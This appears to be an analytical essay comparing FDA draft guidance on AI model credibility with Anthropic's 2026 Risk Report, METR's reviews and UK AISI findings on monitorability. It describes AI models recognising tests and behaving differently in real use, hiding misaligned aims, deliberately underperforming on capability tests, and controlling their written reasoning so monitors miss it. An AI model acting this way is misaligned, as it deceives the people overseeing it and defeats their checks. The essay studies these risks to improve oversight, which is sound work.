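The medium rating for Drug B is too generous for some errors. If the software passes a batch in which a fifth of the vials are underfilled, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one. If only one vial in a thousand is underfilled, the chance is 2%. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread faults but usually misses isolated ones, which only an inspection of every vial is likely to find. If the manufacturer relies on the AI to find isolated faults, it needs strong evidence that the AI can, whatever the samples show.

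When the evidence falls short at step 7, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model. It can also test more rigorously, collect more data, add controls, or try a different kind of model. Otherwise it has to narrow the use or abandon it.

### A model that recognises the test

The FDA doesn't discuss models that behave differently because they detect a test. The closest problem it covers is data drift, when the inputs in real use differ from those in the training data. For this, it recommends testing models on independent data that resemble the intended use and continuing to monitor them.

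That gap is small for Drug A. A model that turns lab values into a risk score gets the same kinds of numbers in a test as in a trial, so it has little to distinguish the two. But the draft covers all kinds of AI, and it mentions processing reports of side effects from drugs already on sale. A language model could do this work, and it might recognise that it was being tested even if the test reports were independent and new to it, because they could still look like a test. An honest summary might also reduce the manufacturer's sales. To detect whether the model behaves differently in real use, someone would have to compare a random sample of its summaries from real use with the original reports. Before launch, the company could replay real reports in a simulated deployment.

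The draft also doesn't cover AI that only helps with tasks such as writing a regulatory submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety or the reliability of study results. A language model that misstated a trial result in the submission would affect both. A company therefore can't be sure the exemption applies unless it checks what the model writes or already trusts it to report results correctly.

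### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's own models as of 15 July, treats models' ability to recognize tests as a central problem. One part covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. This part is about catastrophic harm rather than wrong answers to users, but it bears on honesty because a misaligned model might hide its aims and do well on ordinary tests.

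Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to a commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The argument has eight numbered claims, of which five carry most of the weight:

- The models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about does little expected harm.
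- Severe misalignment that is present everywhere, but that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts would do little expected harm.
- Safeguards, such as monitoring and restrictions on what models can reach, would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known or context-dependent kinds.

Anthropic cites four kinds of evidence for its claim about undiscovered, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judges that two of these make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

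Several moderate pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1, and each piece cuts them to a third. Four independent pieces bring the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic's tests would have exposed misalignment in them. If three of the four pieces relied on the same tests in this way, they would count as one, and the probability would be 10%.

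Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

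Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A "low" risk rating from Anthropic proves little if its methods can't detect a higher risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods would give a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A "low" rating would then reduce the chance of high risk only from 20% to 17%. If the methods rated a high risk as "low" only 10% of the time, a "low" rating would reduce the chance to 2.6%.

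Anthropic saw the review before publication. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company's feedback led to minor changes, mostly in wording, and did not change the conclusions. Anthropic has since announced that independent evaluators will get more access to information than these reviewers had.

### Why trust in a weak model expires

A model can deliberately cause a catastrophe only if it has harmful aims, it is able to carry them out, and the safeguards fail to stop it. If the chances of these are 10%, 1% and 50% respectively, the overall risk is 0.05%. If its successor had a 40% chance of being able to carry out such aims and nothing else changed, the risk would be 2%, forty times as high.

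Developers raise the probability that a model could do harm as a side effect of making their products better. Evidence that a model has good aims or that safeguards work might still hold for its successor, but evidence that a model is too weak to do harm can't hold for long while the developer is trying to make it stronger. Someone who trusts a model because it is weak should decide in advance what gain in ability would end that trust.

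Limited ability is good protection while it lasts, because a model that can't do something is harmless in that respect even if dishonest. But someone has to measure that ability, and a model could deliberately underperform on the tests. Tests can also become too easy. According to a commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated, meaning scores are too high to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

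METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November and covers the same models. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Visible reasoning as a basis for oversight

As models become more able to do harm, the case for trusting them has to depend more on alignment and oversight. Developers often oversee a model by having another model monitor its written reasoning and its actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable. Recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute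 also found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

In May, the institute published a report on how oversight might weaken, drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

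OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves its ability to reason without writing anything down. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

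Progress that makes a model more capable of harm may also make it harder to oversee, so a developer can't assume that oversight will be strong enough by the time the model's limited ability no longer protects against harm.

### Who has to prove what

Under the FDA's proposal, the company has to establish that a model is credible. If either the company or the FDA finds the evidence too weak, the company has to improve it or change how the model is used. The guidance isn't binding, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because they need the FDA to accept their evidence about a drug.

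Anthropic writes its own argument, rates the risk and decides what to do. METR can disagree in public but can't stop a release. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, dropped a commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. In the exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility and says the company has taken many other costly steps for safety.

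The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is good but incomplete. A user who checks 30 answers and finds no errors would estimate an error rate near zero, but the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. If the user considers checking necessary only when the error rate is above 3%, 30 clean answers don't settle whether the model is safe to rely on. A user who requires proof of safety keeps checking, while one who requires proof of danger stops. METR's verdict on Anthropic was similarly inconclusive, with a low best guess and too little evidence to rule out something worse.

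The FDA can demand proof more easily than an AI regulator can, because it asks about outcomes that people can observe. Doctors can see which participants in a trial had a bad reaction to a drug, but nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by misaligned AI to test forecasts against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead. A developer required to prove its model safe might therefore fail even if the model was safe.

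That is a reason not to copy the FDA's standard, but it doesn't justify treating a best guess as proof. When the possible loss is very large, even a small probability can justify a delay. A developer can also follow the FDA's suggestion for weak evidence and rely less on the model, for example by limiting what it can do without a person's approval. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents, a step both took voluntarily.

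### When to assess a model again

The FDA wants manufacturers to plan for reassessment before they start using a model. The plan should specify how they will measure performance, how often, and what results would trigger a new test. A change to the model or to the manufacturing process may mean repeating part of the original assessment. But a manufacturer that rents a language model from another company might not know when the supplier has updated it.

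Anthropic's risk reports each cover a stated period, and the August report assessed the models that existed on 15 July. METR published its first review of that report on 20 October, 97 days after the July date. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5. An outside review that takes this long gives users information mainly about models that the developer is replacing.

An assessment can instead apply to any model within stated limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and for future models within a specified scope. This approach suits trust that depends on limited ability, because a model that exceeds the limits needs a new assessment, however recent the last one was. The limits need a margin because abilities may jump from one model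 to the next. Someone also has to be able to tell when a model has passed the limits, and METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that this can be difficult.

### Who can check the evidence

Under the FDA draft, a company either submits its credibility report or keeps it available to the agency on request, for example during an inspection. This means specialists with no stake in the product can examine the evidence, but the draft includes no request that companies publish it.

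Jurkovic and colleagues could read material that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. Some of it led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report might have trusted the monitoring too much. But Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, though reviewers who know a company can block publication may write more cautiously.

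METR had much more non-public data for the November review. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This protection is useful because it lets readers know when some of the evidence is missing.

Outside review can make a difference without legal power. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. But a developer can avoid such criticism by not inviting reviewers, an option that drug companies don't have with FDA inspections.

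Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from private judgments. But publishing everything could let future models learn test questions from their training data, which is why MASK keeps some of its questions private. A developer could publish its methods, its error rates and examples of what its monitoring missed, and let independent reviewers examine the questions that have to stay secret.
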